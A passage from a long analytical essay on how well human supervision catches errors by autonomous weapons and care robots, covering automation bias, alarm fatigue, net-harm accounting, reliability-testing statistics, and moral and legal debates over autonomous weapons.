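Both accounts could be partly true, since officers can neglect a check that the rules require. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal comparison published by Opinio Juris, also finds some agreement between them and asks what second check follows the machine's initial assessment. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that officers spent only seconds on the check was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. No public record shows how long officers typically spent, so the claim remains unproven.

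If the allegation is accurate, the check could have caught very few errors. At a 10% error rate, 100 of every 1,000 names are wrong. Checking that each person is male would remove any women on the list but none of the men Lavender had wrongly marked as fighters.

The length of the list may help explain such haste. According to the investigation, as reported by Fortune (2024), Israel had previously reserved these assassinations for senior Hamas operatives whom it had thoroughly assessed. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 10,000 names in about 56 hours, but at an hour per name, he would need roughly five years of full-time work. Unlike the Patriot crew, an officer reading a list doesn't usually have a missile coming at him, so commanders can allow more time or approve fewer targets.

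### Alarms that stop getting answers

In care homes, the supervisor is often in another room and comes when an alarm sounds. Hospitals have studied what happens when most alarms are unnecessary. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital for a 2015 study and found that 87% of monitor alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. The more of these unnecessary alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the more slowly she responded to the next one. This slowing, called alarm fatigue, is understandable when so few alarms need action.

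A care home could easily have the same problem. Even after a large reduction in false alarms, the fall detector in the earlier example raised 67 a day for 50 residents. If staff spent three minutes responding to each one, this would take more than three hours a day.

More alarms also don't necessarily mean fewer falls. Ronald Shorr and colleagues (2012) ran a randomised trial in 16 hospital units with more than 27,000 patients. The units that received training and support used bed alarms far more, but their fall rate changed little relative to the other units. A bed alarm prevents a fall only if somebody arrives before the patient falls. The trial is another reason to be cautious about the figures for bed sensors in Japanese care homes.

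### Following a faulty robot

People also defer to robots they have just seen make mistakes. In a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room. Smoke then filled the corridor, a fire alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 went where it pointed instead of leaving the way they had come in. In a follow-up, the robot directed six people towards a dark, blocked room, and only two left by the exit they knew.

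Some participants may have guessed that the fire was staged, or assumed that a university wouldn't put them in danger. An "emergency guide" robot also seems built for emergencies, which is a sensible reason to trust it in a fire. The experiment still shows that one visible mistake may not be enough to make people cautious, but it doesn't show that they will follow any robot anywhere.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found similar deference in simulated decisions to kill, in two experiments published in 2024 with more than 500 participants. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as allies or enemies, then had to remember how one of them was marked and decide whether to fire on it. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell.

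The West Point cadets, by contrast, seldom followed wrong advice, perhaps partly because they could compare visible features with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. The groups and tasks differed in other ways too, but the comparison fits the idea that people are better at rejecting a machine's wrong advice when they can check it against independent information.

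### Why a resident with dementia can't be the safeguard

The person closest to a care robot is usually the one it is helping. That person may feel pain before any sensor detects a problem, so manufacturers could be tempted to give them a stop button and count them as the supervisor.

To use the robot's stop button, a woman with dementia has to notice that something is wrong, understand that the robot is causing it, remember the button, and press it in time. Dementia can impair each of these steps. If she managed each step 80% of the time when the earlier ones had gone well, she would stop the robot in about 41% of cases (0.8^4). If she doesn't remember the incident, she can't warn anyone before it happens again.

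Healthy adults followed Robinette's robot towards an unknown exit, so it is unreasonable to expect better judgment from a person in care who may not know what the machine is for. She might also press the stop button because the robot frightens her, even though it is working properly and is halfway through lifting her out of bed.

A care robot should pause if the person it is handling cries out, stiffens an arm or tries to pull away, whether or not she can explain why. But the software has to recognise her distress, so her reactions aren't an independent check on it. For lifting or dressing, the supervisor needs to be a carer who is present and free to watch.

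### When a person and a machine do better together

Supervision can work well, but results vary greatly between tasks. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

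The pair tended to gain when people were better than the AI to begin with, probably because they could tell when to overrule it. Suppose a machine chooses between two answers and is right with probability a. A supervisor corrects a share c of its mistakes but also overturns a share r of its right answers. She improves on the machine alone only if

(1 − a)c > ar

If a machine is right 95% of the time and its supervisor corrects half of its mistakes, she lowers the overall accuracy once she overturns more than about 2.6% of its right answers. For a machine that is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly stopping an attack on a tank usually does less harm than letting an attack on a bus go ahead. When civilians are nearby, a cautious supervisor may therefore be worth having even if she lowers the accuracy.

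Some designs make good corrections more likely:

- **Showing uncertainty.** Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that displaying an AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but didn't make their joint decisions more accurate. It also can't help with an unfamiliar object that the model scores at 0.98.
- **Slowing the action.** Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made people wait for an AI's suggestion, ask for it, or decide before seeing it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these designs less.
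- **Requiring a reason.** Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. An officer who has to name evidence other than the machine's score can't finish by checking that the target is male, though he could paste the same reason every time.

Managers can also check the people supervising the machine. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns in what they accept. Airport security tests screeners directly by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures and measuring how many they miss. An army could similarly add false entries to a practice target list, and a care home could stage falls to time the response.

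Closer supervision isn't always safer. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a mass ballistic missile attack, which would overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

### Which errors can supervision catch?

A supervisor is most likely to catch an error that develops slowly, is visible to her, and conflicts with something she knows. A carer who knows that a resident's tablets changed yesterday can stop a dispenser from giving out the old ones. An officer who has just heard that families are sheltering in a warehouse can reject it as a target, even if the software recommends it with high confidence.

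A person watching the machine is much less useful if her only information is the picture that misled the software. In fog, she and a vision model may both mistake a water tank for a fuel tank, and her agreement then increases confidence in the identification without any new evidence. Sudden errors, such as a slip while a robot is lifting a patient, are over before she can react. She also can't review an error that produces no alert, as when a monitor misses a fall and the carer down the corridor hears no alarm and assumes the patient is safe.

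Nor does supervision correct a bad decision that the supervisor shares, such as the choice of a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target.

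## How is net harm worked out, and how much testing would show safety?

Some errors get past any supervisor. Whether a weapon or care robot is worth using therefore depends on how much harm it does and on what would happen without it. Net harm is the harm expected with a system in use minus the harm expected under the baseline, summed over everyone affected:

net harm = sum over all people of (expected harm with the system − expected harm under the baseline)

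A negative result means the system reduces harm. "Everyone" includes residents and the carers who hurt their backs, and both civilians and soldiers unless the analyst has a reason to leave soldiers out.

### Harm compared with what?

The table uses invented figures to show how much the baseline matters. Suppose autonomous drones kill 30 civilians in 100 strikes on fuel stores, and a lifting robot injures 4 residents in 10,000 lifts.

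| System | Baseline | Harm under the baseline | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drone (30 deaths) | Artillery | 80 deaths | −50 |
| | Piloted drone | 50 deaths | −20 |
| | No attack | 0 deaths | +30 |
| Lifting robot (4 injuries) | No help | 30 injuries | −26 |
| | Trained carer lifting by hand | 6 injuries | −2 |
| | Ceiling hoist worked by a carer | 2 injuries | +2 |

An autonomous weapon or care robot is fairly judged against what would really happen without it. An advocate can make either machine look good by comparing it with a poor alternative, and a critic can make it look bad by choosing a strong one. If jamming has grounded an army's piloted drones, comparing an autonomous weapon with them is unfair, however accurate they were. It is also unfair for a care home to compare its robot with leaving residents to get up alone if it could buy hoists with the same money.

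The zero for "no attack" counts only deaths from the strikes. The fuel may still supply vehicles that kill people elsewhere, and a full calculation would include those deaths. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares autonomous weapons with similar weapons for which a person authorises each target, and adds that militaries should also consider the risk of not using autonomous weapons.

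Avoiding a frightening risk can increase the death toll. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that this led to significantly more deaths, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) report in *Quantifying Harm*.

### Fewer deaths per strike, more strikes

Total harm can rise even when harm per use falls, if use increases enough. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes with piloted drones, and each kills 0.5 civilians on average, so 50 die. If AI cuts the rate to 0.3 but the army makes 250 strikes, 75 die. That is 20 fewer deaths in the 100 strikes the army would have made anyway, but 45 deaths in the 150 extra ones, so the net harm is 25 deaths.

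The break-even point is 0.5 divided by 0.3, or about 1.67 times as many strikes. In general, a system that cuts the harm per use from a to b reduces total harm only if the number of uses grows by a factor of less than a/b.

Growth on this scale is plausible because cheap drones that need no pilot and keep working under jamming remove two limits on how often an army can attack. The extra strikes might also save lives, for example by destroying weapons that would have killed others, and the calculation should include those lives if someone can show that the strikes saved them.

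The same arithmetic applies to care, but extra use is often welcome there. If the robot in the table lifts residents twice as often as carers did, it injures 8 people where carers would have injured 6. But the extra lifts may let residents go to lunch or into the garden, and being left in bed is itself harmful.

### Who bears the harm?

Net harm can come out at zero even when a machine has plainly harmed someone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone near two camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone can't tell the camps apart. To protect the refugees, it bombs one camp, which turns out to be theirs. The refugees would have died either way, so the bombing doesn't increase the number of refugee deaths.

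Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues propose, the drone still harmed them. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for her than a default level of wellbeing.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. The bombing fails this test because the rebels would have killed the refugees anyway. The definition uses a different test, which lets us keep some facts as they actually were. The rebels didn't kill the refugees, because the bomb already had. If we keep that fact and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

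People often disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues describe software that finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do but misses one that a doctor would probably have caught, and the patient dies. His family compares his death with what a doctor would have achieved. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. A care home would face the same dispute if its fall monitor caught more falls than the night staff used to, but missed one that a carer would have heard. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about the default, but it doesn't settle which side is right.

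Causing a death can also seem worse than failing to prevent one, even when the same number of people die. *Quantifying Harm* describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 20% of patients die, so the net harm is equal under any baseline. Yet doctors systematically prefer the first.

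Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offer a rival definition that measures harm against a default action. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, because they would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options with one another and get 16% and 20% for the two treatments. They object that, with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Similarly, if the default were not to help, a care home that never helped anyone out of bed would harm nobody.

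A total also does not show how harm is distributed. Suppose a robot cuts injuries in a group of homes from 20 a year to 12. Injuries rise from 5 to 9 among residents with dementia and fall from 15 to 3 among the others. Net harm is −8 injuries a year, but the residents with dementia, who are least able to object, are worse off.

*Quantifying Harm* suggests adding a penalty to the total harm when the average harm to a group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. For example, two plans for attacking a town of 100,000 people might each be expected to kill 10 civilians. The first spreads the risk evenly, while the second concentrates it on the 1,000 people who live around a fuel store. Their average risk is then 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the whole town. With a penalty equivalent to 5 deaths, the second plan would count as 15 deaths. Somebody still has to choose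 the penalty and decide in advance which groups to protect.

### One fault in many copies

An average can also hide a small chance of disaster. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones in the air, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing. The expected number of wrong attacks is 10. If the drones fail independently, the actual number will almost certainly be below 30. If a single shared software fault would cause all the failures, the expected number is still 10, but there may be a 99% chance that no drone fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

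Scharre considers shared flaws a key difference between autonomous weapons and weapons that need a person's approval. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, but a flaw in one drone's software is likely to be in every identical drone. He therefore wants militaries to consider "aggregate damage potential", which is how much damage all the autonomous weapons of one type in use at the same time could do before anyone corrected the problem.

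That damage depends partly on how long the weapons can search. Scharre compares two radar-homing weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area by itself for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook civilian objects for enemy radars, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find such an object, and its operators might not be able to recall it.

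Correlated failures also raise the expected harm when they leave people no time to learn from the first one. An army can ground its remaining drones after the first accident if they fail one at a time over several months, but not if they all meet the same trigger, such as the first snowfall, on the same morning.

Shared faults have occurred in practice, though neither of these examples killed anyone. Scharre reports that eight F-22 fighter jets suffered total computer failures when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) reports that Waymo had to recall all its self-driving cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing.

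Care robots have the same weakness. A carer with a bad lifting technique endangers only the people she lifts, but a faulty update to a fall monitor could silence alarms in every home that uses it. But the maker can send a correction to every home at once, while managers have to retrain carers one by one. People can share faults too, as when the US Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the system.

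Even a low failure rate produces many accidents if there are enough opportunities. According to Scharre, 2 of the 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. But 60 Patriot batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. As a share of those observations, the failure rate was tiny. Scharre warns that a weapon with a tested failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would sound safe, yet could hit its own side hundreds of times in a major campaign.

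### How many clean trials are enough?

It takes many trials to show that a failure is rare. If a robot fails on each lift with probability p, and the lifts are independent, its chance of completing n lifts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This formula is the usual starting point for estimating reliability from failure-free tests. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would give a clean run only a 5% chance:

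(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the test would very probably have produced at least one failure.

Suppose a care home has 50 residents who each need eight lifts a day, for a total of 400.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean lifts needed | Time at 400 lifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
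| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 20 years |

A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 lifts would fail on average every 25 days in this home, or about 15 times a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are and how often a carer using a hoist has similar failures.

Such a robot would have a 5% chance of passing the 75-day test. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000 lifts. If it failed once during the test, it would have to complete about 47,000 lifts in total, over nearly 119 days, without failing again.

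Current plans for care robots fall well short of this. If ZEALS's D1 robots injured nobody in their planned 10,000 hours of operation, that would rule out only injury rates above about one per 3,300 hours. At that rate, a robot working ten hours a day would injure someone about every 11 months.

The calculation also assumes the trials are independent, which real ones often aren't. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that failures can cluster when a system stays in difficult conditions for a while, or when a first error corrupts its internal state and makes further errors more likely. They find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless but can make a system look safer than the evidence justifies.

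In the care home, 30,000 lifts would mean lifting the same 50 people about 600 times each. Suppose the robot can't safely lift people with a particular hip problem, and 1 person in 50 has it. There is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of the residents has the problem, so the robot could pass the test and then hurt someone in the next home. For faults that depend on the person, the sample size is 50, and a clean record rules out only faults that affect more than about 6% of people.

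Other evidence can shorten the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that if assessors are already fairly confident that a self-driving car is reliable, statistical methods that account for this confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount. But that confidence needs a sound basis. Scharre recalls that when the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

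### When a clean record stops being good evidence

A test record applies to the software version that was tested, in the conditions of the test. If the robot's maker retrains the model every month, each version performs only about 12,000 lifts in the home. Even if none fails, its record can rule out only failure rates higher than 1 in 4,000. Earlier versions provide some further evidence only if there is reason to think that the update made nothing worse, because retraining can improve one movement and spoil another.

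Moving to a new setting also weakens the evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors tend to either reuse an old record in full or discard it. They propose a way to give it partial weight. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor starts 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The method then calculates the lowest confidence, consistent with these beliefs, that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios in summer.

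With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less.

This example is favourable because the car moves to easier conditions and its software stays the same. A drone tested over open country and then sent over a town faces harder conditions, so an assessor would have little basis for 90% confidence that the town is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work.

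Opponents weaken the inference from testing to safety even more, because they can recreate the conditions in which a drone fails. If the plastic sheeting around Zaporizhzhia's propane tanks works, a failure that occurred once in 10,000 trials could happen at every protected tank. The people who put up such defenses may be civilians trying to protect their homes, and a drone that fails this way could hit something else nearby.

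### What simulation and staged release add

Simulation can supply the missing numbers. A computer can simulate three million lifts in far less than 20 years, deliberately include rare hip problems, and let the robot drop residents without hurting a real person. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that developers may be able to test a system sufficiently if they can automate the tests or have a realistic simulation they can trust.

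But three million simulated lifts without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulator doesn't model residents' fragile skin, the robot can pass every test and still tear real skin. Developers can check for such gaps by running the same few hundred lifts in simulation and on instrumented dummies and comparing the forces, though this check covers only what the dummies can measure.

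Self-driving cars show how much developers can miss before real use. Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who is now an engineering professor, sorted the 2023 crashes in California into four categories:

| Kind of crash | Share | Did developers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes for something that may not exist, and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% | No |
| Car responds badly to someone else's unexpected action | 33% | No |
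| Car fails to detect an obstacle | 10% | Yes |
| Car detects the scene correctly but plans badly | 7% | Yes |

Cummings says the two largest categories emerged only when the cars drove on real roads. She can't confirm that every car in the first category braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, and calls these cases "possible" false detections. She concludes that an army that tests AI weapons only in simulation may never discover some of their faults, so governments should pay for physical test ranges. A range would help with unexpected weather and terrain, but less with civilians and enemies, whose behaviour is hard to stage.

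Releasing a system in stages provides evidence from real use while limiting the harm a hidden fault can do. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". At each stage, assessors cautiously estimate the chance that the next period of use will be failure-free, and they expand use as the evidence grows.

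For example, after 3,000 clean lifts with a carer's hands on the resident, the upper bound on the robot's failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is no higher than that, the next 100 lifts have at least a 90% chance of all being clean. After 30,000 clean lifts, the bound falls to 1 in 10,000, and the next 1,000 lifts have at least a 90% chance if the true rate is within it. A maker can also send each software update to one home before the others, so that a fault common to all the robots shows up while few people are exposed.

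The early stages still have to include the conditions the machine will face later. A drone released in June may show no problem until the first snow, and by then the army may have thousands. The first people exposed also bear more risk than those who come later. A care home can ask residents or their families whether they accept the risk, and can keep a carer beside the robot. An army can start on a test range or over empty sea, but once it moves to inhabited areas, it can't ask the people near its first targets for consent.

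## Do autonomous weapons do more harm than good?

No army has published the figures needed to calculate the net harm of autonomous weapons. Supporters of these weapons rely mostly on evidence about terminal guidance, in which a person still chooses the target, and opponents rely partly on moral arguments that casualty figures could not settle.

### What armies gain

Supporters claim four main benefits, and terminal guidance already provides a good part of each.

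| Claimed benefit | What terminal guidance provides | What choosing its own target would add |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that survive jamming | The drone keeps tracking after the link drops | It could attack where jamming stops a pilot from ever seeing the target |
| Fewer exposed operators | The pilot can stop transmitting once the software has locked on | Nobody has to transmit at all |
| Better accuracy | More hits on the chosen target, according to interviews and a small test | Unknown, because nobody has published hit rates |
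| Faster defence against drones | An interceptor chases whatever the operator selects | No wait for an operator when many drones arrive together |

Armies can also keep soldiers away from the front without autonomy. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely, as Kateryna Bondar reports in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Autonomy would let drones operate without a radio control link. The Hindustan Times points out that a drone without one doesn't give away its operator's position, which matters because both sides hunt drone crews.

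Speed matters most in air defence. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drones reach 500–600 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. The article also describes a Ukrainian interceptor whose operator selects an incoming drone with one click, after which software flies the interceptor to the drone and guides the final approach. In Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed type UAVs*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that autonomy allows a faster response to mass attacks. He was promoting weapons his ministry was buying, but the claim is plausible. At 600 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 10 kilometres in a minute. If an operator needs 10 seconds to choose and check each target, she can deal with only six drones in that time. Letting the software choose would remove this limit. Commanders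 can also best make up for what the software can't sense when interceptors are used in closed airspace.

### Where the 70–80% hit rate comes from

Bondar's report is the source of an often-repeated claim that AI raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. On the day the report came out, Breaking Defense (2025) described this as a three- or four-fold increase in the odds of hitting Russian targets.

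The report describes no trial that measured these rates. Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. These people know the front well, but manufacturers benefit from high figures, and several interviewees may have been repeating the same estimate.

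The figures also measure terminal guidance. A strike counts as a success if it lands within what operators call a "reasonable radius", so the drone probably hits the tank or trench but may miss its weak points. Hit rates like these don't account for whether the operator chose a lawful target or who was standing beside it. When the report came out, Bondar told GZERO that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

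The size of the gain depends on which pilots the software replaces. Front-line operators told CSIS that the success rate for most missions with small, cheap drones is 10–15%, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. A 75% hit rate would be five times the 15% rate, but only one and a half times the 50% rate. Bondar also reports that attacks that used to take eight or nine drones often take one or two with the software. Eight or nine drones per hit implies a success rate of about 12%, so the comparison seems to be with ordinary pilots. That comparison is reasonable for an army short of experts, since soldiers can learn to use the software in a day or less.

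The military case doesn't depend on the 70–80% figure. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law claims that its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10–20% to the cost of a drone, according to the Hindustan Times. The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate, so if the price rises by 20% and the hit rate only doubles, each hit costs 60% of what it did before. Even at that price, the module would lower the cost per hit if it raised the hit rate by more than 20%. But cheaper hits may lead an army to attack more often, which can raise total deaths even if each attack kills fewer civilians.

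Ukraine has since run a test with published conditions. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle and hit it without the pilot's help, according to *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the Ukrainian ministry's September 2026 statement that claimed a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes since the start of the year. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* adds that each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

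Passing such a short test says little about the exact hit rate. A drone that hits with probability p scores at least two hits in three attempts with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

A drone with a 50% hit rate would pass half the time, and one with a 75% hit rate would pass about 84% of the time. Six passes out of seven fit Bondar's figures, but could plausibly also occur if the true rates were somewhat lower. The published conditions also include no hand-flown drones for comparison, no jamming and no civilian vehicles to avoid.

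In the English text of the ministry's statement, a human decides to carry out the strike, whereas in Censor.NET's report a human decides to use the AI. Someone who switches on target-seeking software and sends a drone over a town has decided to use the AI but may not have chosen a target.

### Could machines respect the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons in the late 2000s. His argument runs roughly as follows:

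1. Soldiers sometimes break the laws of war, often out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
2. A machine has no such emotions and no need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target.
3. For some narrow missions, engineers will be able to give a machine sensors and rules good enough to follow the law more reliably than soldiers do.
4. Armies should fight in whatever way leads to fewer unlawful deaths, so they should use machines for those missions.

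Good evidence supports the first premise. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

The second premise accounts for a machine's lack of fear but not its lack of compassion and shame, which restrain people. A soldier can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a machine would carry it out if the crowd matched its target profile. An expendable drone can wait longer than a frightened soldier can, but only if its owners program it to, and they may prefer it to attack before its battery runs out.

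The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against written rules and blocks it unless the rules allow it. But a rule against attacking people who have surrendered is useless if the sensors can't detect surrender, and published tests of target recognition come nowhere near showing that they can. Arkin accepted that the technology wasn't ready and supported a moratorium until such weapons could do at least as well as soldiers.

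An army could also get part of the benefit without autonomy by installing a governor that only blocks attacks, such as any shot at a marked hospital, and leaving a person to choose the targets. The hospital would then be hit only if both the soldier and the software made a mistake. Arkin's argument supports full autonomy only if the machine alone does better than a person with a governor, or if jamming or lack of time makes that combination impossible.

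### Is a weapon that sees safer than an unguided shell?

Another defence of autonomous weapons is that they should kill fewer bystanders than the weapons they would replace. The army will attack in any case, and an unguided shell lands almost anywhere near its target, whereas a weapon with a camera can steer onto the target.

The difference in accuracy can be enormous. Gunners describe scatter by the "circular error probable" (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the shells land. In a simple model, the chance that a shell lands within a distance r is

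1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

Suppose the CEP is 200 metres, which is realistic for an unguided shell at long range. Each shell then has a 0.7% chance of landing within 20 metres of the aim point. The gunners would have to fire 100 shells to have an even chance of landing at least one that close, and about 50 would land more than 200 metres away. In a town, many of those would hit homes. A drone that hits three times in four would need one or two attempts, usually with a much smaller warhead.

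This is a strong argument for guidance, but a guided weapon doesn't have to choose its own target. A person can pick the vehicle and let terminal guidance steer the weapon to it. The two weapons also fail differently. A stray shell lands near a place that a person selected, while an autonomous drone that mistakes a bus for an army truck can hit the bus squarely, anywhere in its search area.

Showing pilots their targets on video also does not ensure restraint. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones killed more civilians in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon did, even though pilots typically watch the target on video until the end. Some of those pilots may have misidentified what they saw, and others may have attacked civilians on purpose. Better recognition could reduce the mistakes but would not prevent deliberate attacks.

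The argument is strongest when jamming has ruled out terminal guidance as well, and the army must choose between shelling a position and sending autonomous drones to it. If soldiers have watched the position and know that civilians have left, the drones could well do less harm than shelling.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who objects to robot companions, made an influential argument against autonomous weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, though nobody ordered it to. A just war, he argues, requires that somebody can fairly bear responsibility for such deaths. He then considers the candidates:

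- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the machine could choose badly, and they couldn't predict what it would learn after leaving their hands.
- **The commander** sent the aircraft out, but her orders didn't determine whom it attacked.
- **The machine** made the choice, but nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow argues that using an autonomous weapon is wrong if no one can fairly be held responsible for what it does. He compares it to sending child soldiers into battle, because they also act with some independence but aren't fully responsible for what they do.

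Many critics dispute the step about the commander. They argue that she knew the weapon might choose an unexpected target and launched it anyway, so she is responsible for taking that risk, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility can also be shared among commanders, politicians and developers, according to how much each controlled what the weapon did. Either reply covers the strike on Zaporizhzhia fairly easily, because whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can't plausibly blame its software for endangering the people there.

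Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) deny that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. They compare weapons to bridges. A society decides how often it will tolerate a collapse, and if engineers meet that standard and a bridge still falls, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Armies already treat some deaths this way, for example when a well-made missile develops an undetectable fault and hits a house. On this view, the priority is to set the tolerated failure rate in advance and hold people responsible for exceeding it. An army would need a very large number of tests to know whether it had met a strict standard, as the calculations on clean trials showed.

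Sparrow can answer that a missile with a broken fin doesn't select its victims. This difference matters only to the extent that the machine's selection resembles a soldier's decision. A small classifier that scores shapes in a picture seems more like the broken fin, so Sparrow's argument is weaker against today's drones than against the more independent machines he had in mind.

Autonomous weapons can also leave a gap in legal responsibility. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove that a commander meant her drone to hit a school. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states pay for serious harm that their weapons cause unlawfully, even if no individual committed a crime. Victims could then claim compensation from the state responsible, though they would still have to show whose drone it was and what it did.

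### Would cheaper attacks make war more likely?

Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers would die. If a government thinks an objective is worth the lives of 50 of its soldiers, it won't attack when it expects to lose 200, but it may when it expects to lose 10. Autonomous weapons that replace soldiers could therefore lead to wars that would not otherwise happen, and every death in those wars would count as harm from the weapons.

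Most of the evidence concerns piloted drones. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used survey experiments and concluded that drones had important but nuanced effects on Americans' support for military action. But surveys measure what voters say about hypothetical attacks, and leaders weigh many other factors, including money, sanctions and retaliation.

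Machines can also make a crisis less dangerous, because losing one is easier to accept than losing a pilot. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's war games, national security professionals also responded less forcefully when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed plane. But they were more willing to send drones on risky missions, so there may be more such incidents, each less likely to turn into a war.

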